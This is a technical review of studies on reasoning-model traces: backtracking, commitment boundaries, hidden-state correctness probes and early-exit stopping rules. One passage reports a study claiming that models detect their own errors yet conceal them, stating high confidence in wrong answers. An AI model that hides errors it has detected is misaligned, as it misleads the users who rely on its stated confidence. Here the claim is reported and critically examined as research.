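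They then tried triggering reconsideration by querying the model again after its first attempt, with an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong ones. The instruction made almost no difference on crosswords or Rush Hour. On math, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6 points but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4. The study doesn't include a second attempt without the instruction, so the gains may come partly from having another try.

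On math, the gain from reconsidering was 15.4 points when the first attempt had high entropy and 5.8 points otherwise. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro take this as evidence that reconsidering helps most when the model is uncertain. But a fresh attempt could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time overall, but only 20 per cent of the time in its high-entropy attempts. If it starts over after one of those attempts, its accuracy will rise by 30 points on average, because the new attempt has the usual 50 per cent chance of being right.

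One of their own analyses fits this explanation. When they compared attempts at the same problem and controlled for whether the first answer was right, the entropy of the first attempt hardly predicted success on the second (odds ratio 1.02). In a much smaller test with differently worded instructions, the relationship was strong (odds ratios 2.2 to 2.5). It's therefore unclear whether a model's entropy is a good guide to when it should reconsider.

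### Backtracking after the answer has settled

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a trace where the answer settles and compared the text before and after it. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on math, logic puzzles and science questions. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence based on the probability of the answer's first token.

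The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i. For example, if the confidence after five successive sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.85 and 0.90, the boundary is the fourth sentence, which raises confidence by 0.73. Real traces often had a similarly abrupt jump. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

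The boundary came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through Gemma's traces, depending on the test set, and 43 to 68 per cent of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends more on the model than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasize difficulty. Scalena and colleagues left out questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which probably removed many of the easy questions where answers settle earliest. This may be why difficulty mattered less in their results.

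Before the boundary, models often held a different answer with some confidence, then dropped it. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when this happened and 306 when the model went straight to its final answer. Different attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same wrong answers. This suggests that at least some of the reasoning before the boundary involves a real choice between answers.

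To compare backtracking before and after the boundary, Scalena and colleagues counted sentences with a marker such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. The markers were about equally common on both sides. For example, roughly 12 per cent of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after the boundary. "Let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary in two of the three models, but no marker became consistently more or less common across all three.

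*Oops, Wait* (2026), a study of such words in reasoning traces, distinguishes between uses of "wait" before and after the jump in the answer's probability. Before the jump, the word typically introduces an alternative or extends the current line of thought, as in "Wait, but in this case". Afterwards, it usually introduces a check of an answer the model has already reached, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". The number of markers can therefore stay the same while the model actually changes its mind less often.

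*Oops, Wait* also finds that many occurrences of "wait" are close to a jump. Some backtracking may therefore be connected to the moment when the answer settles, even if "wait" is about as common before that moment as after it.

The answer rarely changes after the boundary, so the checks there could be a habit from training. But the model could still be uncertain about an answer that is settled in this sense. Scalena and colleagues report that confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its value without reasoning and its value at the end of the trace. If those values are 0.1 and 0.9, confidence could fall as low as 0.55, which would give the model good reason to check its answer.

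The comparison also probably leaves out traces in which the model stays uncertain and backtracks until the end. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, which should exclude most traces that end in a wrong answer or without a clear favourite. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found much more late backtracking in wrong traces than in right ones.

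Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the final answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME and forced a new answer. The answer stayed the same 95 per cent of the time when they changed 20 per cent of the numbers after the boundary, and 61 per cent of the time when they changed 20 per cent of those before it. When they changed half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same 72 per cent of the time for changes after the boundary and 27 per cent for changes before it.

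This comparison gave the model an advantage when the researchers altered numbers after the boundary, because it could still read the intact working before it. When they altered the earlier numbers, they removed the later text, which might have helped the model recover. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed the answer 28 per cent of the time, so the model doesn't ignore that text. It may have no reason to change its answer when the checks come out right. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text might serve other purposes, such as calibrating the model's confidence.

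They also trained a probe to detect the boundary during generation, so they could stop the model there. On MATH-500, this saved 26 per cent of the tokens while keeping 98 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's accuracy, or 39 per cent of the tokens while keeping 89 per cent of the accuracy. On logic puzzles, it saved only 6 per cent of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent. So some of the text that was cut was still useful, at least where the probe detected the boundary too early.

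### How the measures of uncertainty differ

Token entropy gives the strongest apparent link between backtracking and uncertainty. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each trace. The most common of these include hedges such as "maybe" and "perhaps", along with "wait", "check" and "hold".

This link results partly from how uncertainty is measured. Token entropy is high wherever the model might backtrack, whether or not it is unsure of the answer, as in the earlier example of a model choosing between "so" and "wait".

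Averaging entropy over the whole trace can also hide brief uncertainty. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which looks for the most useful training examples, argues that averages over long traces mask important local signals. Suppose a trace has 600 tokens, and entropy is 2 bits for each of the 20 tokens around a difficult decision and 0.3 bits for each of the rest. The average is about 0.36 bits, barely above the 0.3 bits it would be without the decision. The measure used by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro could therefore miss a brief rise in uncertainty even if that rise caused the shift.

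Backtracking can also lower the average, because a model that redoes a calculation repeats many expressions from earlier in the trace, and repeated text is easy to predict. This might contribute to the negative relationship on math, although d'Aliberti and Ribeiro didn't test it.

Measures based on the answer avoid some of these problems. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) samples five answers after each step of a solution and computes their entropy. On MATH-500, accuracy was 63.7 per cent when the entropy fell consistently from step to step and 30.4 per cent when it didn't. Confidence based on token probabilities became less reliable as the model approached its answer, with its average gap from actual accuracy growing from 0.19 at the start to 0.31 at the eighth step.

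However, five samples give only a rough estimate of entropy. If a model gives one answer 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, all five samples will give the first answer about a third of the time. The measured entropy is then 0, although the true value is 0.72 bits. A small fall or rise from one step to the next may therefore be due to chance.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* describes earlier work which found that token entropies within the trace did not indicate whether the model was converging on its final output. That work also favoured looking at the answer, specifically the entropy of its first token.

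The probe in Boppana et al. predicts the answer the model will eventually choose, whereas a forced answer in Scalena et al. shows what the model can answer if it stops now. The two can differ, as in the earlier example of a long multiplication, so backtracking could follow uncertainty about one and not the other.

### Definitions of backtracking and controls for difficulty

The definition of backtracking affects both how common it appears and when it seems to occur. R1's rate of 0.038 inflection points per step on MMLU implies about 1.5 in a trace of 40 steps. Under d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's stricter definition, only about 5 per cent of R1's traces on MATH-500 contained a shift. The questions and token limits also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from reconsiderations that don't change the model's approach, which count as inflection points but not as shifts.

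A count of markers such as "wait" includes both checks of a settled answer and real changes of direction. Suppose 10 per cent of sentences begin with "wait" throughout a trace, but the word introduces alternatives before the boundary and checks after it. Counting markers would show no link with uncertainty, even though counting abandoned ideas would show a strong one. The finding that markers are equally common on both sides is therefore good evidence that not every "wait" is a sign of doubt, but it doesn't rule out a link between uncertainty and changes of mind.

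The three studies also differ in how well they control for difficulty. Boppana and colleagues, who compared traces on different questions, found the clearest positive result. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem and found that the relationship varied by task. Scalena and colleagues compared parts of the same trace, an even stricter control, and found no consistent difference.

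Difficulty may explain the link, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. R1 has 671 billion parameters and writes long traces, whereas most of the traces that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro analysed came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of a few hundred tokens. Scalena and colleagues used other models and counted words rather than changes of course. A better test would apply one measure of answer uncertainty and one definition of backtracking to many attempts at the same problem by the same model.

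None of the three studies compares the model's uncertainty about proposed answers it backtracks from with its uncertainty about answers it commits to. Cheng and colleagues do measure the model's confidence when it proposes an answer, and they also change that confidence experimentally to see whether the model backtracks less.

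## What hidden states reveal about whether an answer is right

Probes on a reasoning model's hidden states can often predict whether an answer in the trace is right. But much of this success comes from detecting that a problem is hard, and a classifier given only the text sometimes does about as well. There is less evidence that hidden states distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem, and none of these studies shows that the model itself uses the information.

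### Building a correctness probe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built probes for the answers that appear partway through a trace. They followed these steps:

1. They had a model solve up to 1,000 training problems and divided each trace into paragraphs.
2. They started a new chunk at each paragraph that contained one of seven keywords or phrases, such as "wait", "verify" or "another way".
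3. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each chunk, if it had one, and labelled it right or wrong. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into a neighbouring chunk that had one.
4. They recorded the hidden state of each chunk's last token at the model's last layer.
5. They trained a small network to predict the label from that hidden state, and tested it on problems it hadn't seen.

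In the earlier invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, "Wait" would start a new chunk if it opened a paragraph, but "But let me check" wouldn't, because it contains none of the keywords. The trace would therefore supply two training examples: the answers 53, labelled wrong, and 47, labelled right.

The probe's output is

p = σ(ReLU(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

Here h is the hidden state, a list of up to several thousand numbers. W₁ and b₁ turn it into another list, ReLU replaces the negative entries with 0, and W₂ and b₂ combine the resulting entries into a single number z. σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts z into a probability, so a z of 0 gives 0.5 and a z of 2 gives 0.88. In many cases the best probe skipped the intermediate list and computed z from a weighted sum of the entries of h.

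The probe has to be tested on new problems. Hidden states from the same trace resemble each other, so a probe could otherwise score well by matching test states to a trace in its training data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by keeping all the states from a question in the same set, either training or test.

### Results for math and logic

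Zhang and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and five distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on problems from GSM8K, MATH, the AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. They report that every probe had an AUROC above 0.7 when trained and tested on the same kind of problem, and that the best, for the 32B distilled model on the AIME, exceeded 0.9. That figure comes from 104 answers to 25 problems, because the researchers discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens.

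They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar predicted probabilities of being right, then averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the share that were right in each group. They describe this error as below 0.1, but a few of the published values are higher, up to 0.14. One of the AUROCs is 0.67.

Some of the well-calibrated probes were barely informative. For the 8B Llama version of R1 on KnowLogic, the calibration error was only 0.07, but the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, was 0.23. About 44 per cent of the answers were right, so giving every answer a probability of 0.44 would produce a gap of 0.25, which is only slightly worse. The probe improved more on a constant guess on MATH, where 77 per cent of the answers were right. Its gap there was 0.14, compared with about 0.18 for the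 constant guess.

The table shows how well probes for the 8B model carried over to other problem sets. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
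| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on math did poorly on logic puzzles, but so did the probe trained on those puzzles. The logic probe ranked math answers fairly well, so the two domains seem to share part of the signal. Calibration transferred much less well. On the AIME, the calibration error was at least 0.25 for all three probes, so stopping a trace at a threshold chosen on other problems is risky.

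Probes have similar limits in other settings. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that probes transfer reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain but not consistently to new domains. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that on medical questions, changing the specialty lowered AUROC by about 0.03 and changing the language style lowered it by about 0.10. The drop from switching to another collection of questions varied widely.

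### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hidden states predict if an answer the model hasn't yet reached will be correct. They trained a probe on the 8B model's hidden states at the end of each paragraph, labelling each state by whether the next answer was correct. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69 per cent halfway through and 79 per cent at the end.

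These accuracies are hard to judge because always predicting "right" would probably be correct about 77 per cent of the time. The researchers weighted the training to balance right and wrong answers, which can lower accuracy even when the probe ranks answers well. The balance doesn't affect AUROC in this way, and AUROC also rose as the model got closer to its answer.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested much earlier points in the trace, using Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. Predictions based on token entropy and length combined reached at most 0.59. David concludes that the model assesses its own chances of success within a few tokens.

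Balancing the two groups doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. The model solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones, so a score based only on a problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, but problems in the same group still differ in difficulty.

The length limit is another problem. David let the model write at most 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces were unfinished at that limit. The model got about 621 problems wrong. If the unfinished traces counted as wrong, most of the errors came from running out of tokens, and the probe was largely predicting which problems have short solutions.

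*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) probes hidden states before the model writes anything. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76. A linear probe can therefore perform poorly even when the information is present, because it may be stored in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### A looped model

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested early prediction with more controls. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times on each token, producing hidden states that can be probed on every pass. Its task was to classify statements in synthetic logic questions as true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states for the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test included only attempts in which the model hadn't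 yet given an answer.

The probe predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple text classifier based on word frequencies and 0.515 for token probabilities. Only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, so these figures are imprecise, but the probe's lead over both other methods was larger than chance would explain.

A stronger text classifier removed the probe's lead. Kirin trained DeBERTa, a language model designed for reading text rather than generating it, on the question and the same 48 tokens, and it scored 0.770. However, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each attempt by the first answer it stated instead of the last, while the probe's score stayed at 0.777.

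Question difficulty explained much of the rest. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, together scored 0.681, and hidden states scored 0.683. Combining them all raised the score to 0.734, but the 95 per cent interval for the improvement was −0.006 to 0.109, so hidden states may have added nothing.

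### Uncertainty over the course of a trace

The model's output probabilities also contain information about whether an answer is right. Grünefeld and colleagues tracked uncertainty along each reasoning trace with three measures: entropy, the quantity p(1 − p) for a token with probability p, and an estimate of how much p would vary if the model's weights were slightly different. They calculated each measure for the next token and for the eventual answer, which gave six curves per trace. They summarized each curve by its average near the start, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line.

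A classifier using these 30 numbers predicted correctness on GSM8K with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and 0.801 when given only the first 300 tokens. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct traces. Most of the predictive power came from uncertainty about the next token, so token entropy carries some information about whether the answer is right.

On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, AUROCs for the five models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. A conventional model with half a billion parameters scored highest. The two reasoning models, a distilled version of R1 and Qwen3-0.6B, reached 0.786 and 0.727. Grünefeld and colleagues generated one trace per question, so their results don't show whether the curves reflect how an attempt is going or how hard the question is.

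### Difficulty as a shortcut

A probe can predict correctness by detecting the type of question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that mixes easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with other questions about events after it. A probe that detects the year 2025 in the question would predict correctness well. The paper argues that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats a classifier that uses such features of the question.

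Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how this affects AUROC, which compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are attempts at the same problem. If λ is 1 per cent, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 between problems will score about 0.9 overall, even if it does no better than chance within problems. With one attempt per problem, as in the studies by David and by Grünefeld and colleagues, λ is 0 and the overall AUROC measures only comparisons between problems.

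Predictors can achieve a high AUROC from problem difficulty alone. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers was correct from whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. This method reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the question or the trace behind the answer. For 92 per cent of the problems, there was only one other attempt.

Bulut then closely reproduced David's test with a 7B distilled version of R1, using 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts each. After four tokens, the overall AUROC was 0.849. Among attempts at the same problem, it was 0.496, which is no better than guessing. Only 22 problems had enough right and wrong attempts for this comparison. The within-problem AUROC stayed close to 0.5 at all ten points tested, up to token 512. The overall AUROC fell to about 0.55 by token 64, perhaps because the hidden states carried less information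 about the question as the model wrote more.

A second probe, trained after removing each problem's average hidden state, reached at most 0.556 within problems. But in three of the 22 problems, right and wrong attempts were easy to tell apart from the start. In two of these three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

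These results are strong evidence against the claim that a model's hidden states indicate within a few tokens whether an attempt will succeed. They apply less directly to the work of Zhang and colleagues, who took hidden states from just after the model gave an answer, usually much later in the trace. Bulut predicts that Zhang and colleagues' figures would also shrink considerably if they compared answers to the same problem.

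The published counts support this prediction. For the 8B model on MATH, Zhang and colleagues tested 3,380 answers from 491 traces, or about seven per trace. If 77 per cent were right, there were about 2,600 right answers and 780 wrong ones, which form roughly two million pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A trace with seven answers can contain at most 12 such pairs, so 491 of these traces would contain fewer than 6,000, or 0.3 per cent of the total. The AUROC of 0.84 therefore shows almost nothing about whether the probe can distinguish right from wrong answers within the same trace, which a model would need to do to decide when to stop.

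### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Kirin found a clearer signal when comparing attempts at the same question. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt by the looped model at the same logic question, the probe scored the right attempt higher 74 per cent of the time. The score seems partly to reflect how soon the model would answer. In most pairs, the wrong attempt answered first, and the probe did well only on those. Across all 237 available pairs, it ranked 76 per cent correctly when the wrong attempt answered first and 52 per cent otherwise.

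This looks like a model rushing to a wrong answer. The pattern was also detectable in the early text, where the word-frequency classifier ranked 75 per cent of the 73 pairs correctly. On GSM8K, the probe ranked only 53 per cent of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models detect their own errors and conceal them, though its evidence comes mostly from conventional models. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at the end of the trace predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones.

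To check whether the probe was only detecting problem difficulty, they generated five attempts at each of 50 problems. In three of four conventional models, the probe gave clearly higher error scores to wrong attempts than to right ones at the same problem, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong attempts. In the distilled version of R1, wrong attempts scored slightly lower than right ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and only 14 problems had both.

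Another of their experiments suggests that the probe is a poor guide to whether an individual attempt is right. They sampled up to 12 attempts per problem and chose the one to which the probe gave the lowest error score. With 12 attempts, this gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a random choice and 75 per cent for a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. At least one attempt was right on 88 per cent of problems for the smaller model and 91 per cent for the larger, so a probe that could reliably identify correct attempts should have done much better.

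### What the text already shows

Hidden states add information beyond the trace only if a probe on them beats a good classifier that reads the text. After the first reasoning step, Yuan and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 and their word-frequency classifier 0.59, which they take as evidence of concealment. But in the looped-model study, DeBERTa did much better than a word-frequency classifier on the same text, so such a classifier can miss much of what the text contains.

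*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter standard, requiring in advance that a probe beat the best alternative without hidden states by 0.05 AUROC. On hard math problems, the probe reached 0.81 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A classifier using eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe missed the required margin, but adding its score to the text features improved the prediction.

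They also examined which errors the probe failed to catch. They had the model continue several times from points along each wrong trace and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. In some traces success remained possible throughout, while in others one step, such as a sign error, left almost no chance of recovery. For Qwen3-8B, the probe gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 47 per cent of the wrong traces where success had remained possible and to 81 per cent of those ruined by a single step.

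A model may remain just as confident after making a sign error, and a probe that partly measures this confidence would miss the mistake. Other explanations are possible, because a second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, gave the ruined traces lower scores than the recoverable ones. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that predicted a late step from the length of the trace.

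### Correctness and the model's own judgement

A correctness probe and a probe for the model's final answer can use the same hidden states but measure different things. If a model has settled on B and the right answer is C, a final-answer probe, such as Boppana and colleagues', should give B a high probability, while a correctness probe should give it a low one. But if the model is right 90 per cent of the time, a probe that only detects whether it has settled on an answer could still predict correctness well.

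Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated a model's judgement of its answer from the answer's actual correctness by looking at cases where the model was confidently mistaken about its answer. Standard correctness probes often gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right answers that it rejected. The signal for the model's judgement also carried over to new domains, but the signal for correctness did not. A probe that works on new kinds of problem may therefore be detecting whether the model believes its answer is right.

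This makes such a probe less useful for checking answers. It is more relevant to whether uncertainty drives backtracking, though, because a model can respond to its own state but not to the answer key. Lu studied conventional models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for long reasoning traces.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) finds that probes can recover the right result of a calculation from a model's hidden states even when the model gives a wrong one. The hidden states also contain the numbers in the question, so the probes might have learned to do the arithmetic themselves. The paper finds some evidence against this, but not enough to conclude that the model has a clean internal record of the right answer.

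### Whether the model uses the information

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. Their main evidence is that the 8B model kept writing after the probe had given an answer a high score. When they stopped traces on MATH at the first answer the probe scored above 0.85, the model used 24 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent without early stopping. At a threshold of 0.9, the model used 19 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy was unchanged.

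Stopping at a probe threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.5 per cent for stopping after a fixed number of answers with about the same token use. The probe could have achieved this by detecting which problems were hard, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within a trace. A rule that stops at the first answer on easy problems and continues on hard ones would also beat a fixed number.

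The savings show that much of the later text was unnecessary on these problems, but it is less clear that the model failed to use information it had. If the probe is well calibrated, answers with a score of 0.85 are wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so checking them makes sense if the model isn't penalised for extra tokens. The researchers also trained the probe on thousands of labelled answers. The model doesn't have these, and it may be unable to read the information from its own hidden states.

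The model might equally be using some of this information already. The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of a chunk, and that same state determines how likely the next word is to be "wait". If the model tends to recheck wrong answers and finish after right ones, the probe could predict correctness partly by detecting whether the model is about to recheck or finish.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, criticize the study for testing only the last layer and leaving unfinished traces out of parts of the analysis. They also note that MATH was public before these models were trained, so the probe might detect memorized answers. To avoid this, they trained a tiny model from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle in which the solver combines six numbers to reach a target and backtracks from dead ends.

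By the end of the trace, probes on this model predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers then steered the model along the directions that separated right from wrong reasoning, but this did not consistently improve accuracy. In one test on 256 problems, steering corrected five wrong answers and made four correct answers wrong. Kirin also failed to get reliable improvements from steering, as did Yuan and colleagues, who call the signal "diagnostic, not causal".

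That conclusion goes further than the experiments allow. Making a model more confident wouldn't give it the right answer, so accuracy could stay the same even if the model used its confidence to decide when to recheck. In the puzzle model, steering did change how long its traces were and how often it backtracked.

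## Stopping the reasoning early

Early-exit methods end a trace when a signal suggests the model is ready to answer. They often save a fifth or more of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. But cutting every trace at the same length can save almost as much, so the saving alone doesn't show that the signal reflects the model's state.

### How an early exit works

An early-exit rule consists of checkpoints, a signal and a threshold. The model reasons until it reaches a checkpoint, such as the end of a paragraph or the word "wait". The software computes the signal, for example the model's confidence in the answer it would give now. If the signal passes the threshold, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model writes its answer. Otherwise the model continues reasoning.

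Suppose a trace would run to 6,000 tokens if nothing interrupted it, and the software checks it every 1,000 tokens. The right answer is 96, and the invented results are:

| Tokens so far | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if stopped here | 120 | 84 | 84 | 96 | 96 |
| Confidence score | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

A threshold of 0.9 stops the trace at 3,000 tokens. This saves half the tokens but returns 84, a wrong answer that the model would have corrected within the next 1,000 tokens. A threshold of 0.96 stops the trace at 5,000 tokens and returns the right answer, but saves only 17 per cent.

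If the scores are well calibrated, about 8 per cent of the answers that score 0.92 are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of those that score 0.97. The model would have got some of these questions wrong even if it had kept reasoning. Stopping early can also prevent an error, if the model would later have abandoned a right answer.

### Confidence in a trial answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, proposed a rule called DEER, which later studies often use for comparison. Each time the model writes "wait", DEER replaces the word with a prompt for a final answer. The model writes a trial answer, and its confidence is

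C = (1/n) Σ max p(aᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens in the trial answer and max p(aᵢ) is the probability of the most likely token at position i. If C exceeds a threshold of about 0.95, DEER ends the trace. If not, it deletes the trial answer and the model carries on.

In four distilled versions of R1, DEER shortened responses by 30 to 43 per cent on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the 2026 version of the paper, which covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks, it shortened traces by 19 to 80 per cent and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 per cent.

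The accuracy gains in the first version probably come partly from a weak baseline. Without DEER, the 1.5B model scored 5.6 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so many of its responses can't have contained a usable answer. Yang, Si and colleagues always took the most likely token, which can make a model get stuck repeating itself, and they describe one trace in which the model never stopped checking its work. When Tan, He and colleagues (2025) sampled tokens instead in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, the same model scored 24.8 per cent with the same length limit. DEER may therefore have raised accuracy largely by cutting off endless traces.

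DEER's results also depend on which word triggers a check. When it checked the 14B model at "alternatively" instead of "wait", average accuracy rose from 69.3 to 72.6 per cent, but the reduction in reasoning length fell from 43 to 31 per cent. "Alternatively" is rarer, so the model had usually completed more of a line of reasoning by the time DEER asked for an answer.

### Entropy after the end-of-thinking token

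EAT, the method of Wang, McInerney and colleagues described earlier, doesn't need a trial answer. After each paragraph it measures the entropy E of the token that would follow an end-of-thinking token, and updates a running mean M and a running variance V:

M ← (1 − α)M + αE

V ← (1 − α)V + α(E − M)²

With α = 0.2, V reflects roughly the last five paragraphs. EAT ends the trace when V falls below a threshold, meaning that the entropy has stopped changing, whether it is high or low. EAT would therefore also stop a model that remained evenly split between two answers.

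EAT reduced token use by 12 to 22 per cent on MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME without lowering accuracy, and it did better than a fixed token limit. Each check takes about as much computation as generating one token. On GPQA, however, the published comparison includes only questions that the model eventually solved. On many of the questions it didn't solve, the entropy never settled and EAT used the full token allowance.

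A model other than the one reasoning can compute the entropy. Wang, McInerney and colleagues used a 1.5B model to decide when a 70B model should stop, and a 4B model to do the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At least some of the information about when to stop must therefore be in the text of the trace.

### Repeated answers

Another kind of rule is to force an answer at regular intervals and stop when the answers agree. A trace in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) shows how this can fail. In the problem, Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model has to find how old Allen will be in ten years. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens. When the researchers forced an answer after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens, it gave 99, 99, 112, 119, and then the correct answer, 109, three times.

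The right answer is 109. A rule that stops at the first repeated answer would stop after 128 tokens and return 99, which is Allen's current age. But waiting for the model to finish wastes about half the trace, since the model could already give the right answer after 512 tokens.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested 3,520 stopping rules on competition math, all specified in advance and based on repeated answers. None both saved tokens and met the paper's safety standard, but a rule based on confidence in a trial answer did. The paper attributes this to placeholder answers, which a model often gives when forced to answer too soon and can repeat several times before abandoning.

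### Signals from hidden states

Zhang and colleagues' probe, which saved 24 per cent of tokens on MATH, reads hidden states at answers already in the trace. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) builds its signal into speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The draft model already uses the large model's hidden states, and SpecExit trains it to also predict the model's confidence, how far the reasoning has progressed, and how many tokens remain. The method needs no extra queries.

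To create the training data, the researchers cut each trace off after successive paragraphs and found the earliest point at which the model gave the same answer as it did after the full trace. SpecExit therefore learns to detect when the model has reached its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

The table compares it with DEER on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. HumanEval+ is a set of programming tasks and ARC-Challenge a set of school science questions.

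| Benchmark | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, DEER | Accuracy, SpecExit | Tokens saved, DEER | Tokens saved, SpecExit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.3% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 32% | 54% |
| MATH500 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 96.8% | 27% | 29% |
| AIME | 86.7% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 9% | 9% |
| HumanEval+ | 90.9% | 86.6% | 89.6% | 20% | 15% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.7% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 0% | 22% |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.6% | 94.6% | 94.5% | 44% | 68% |

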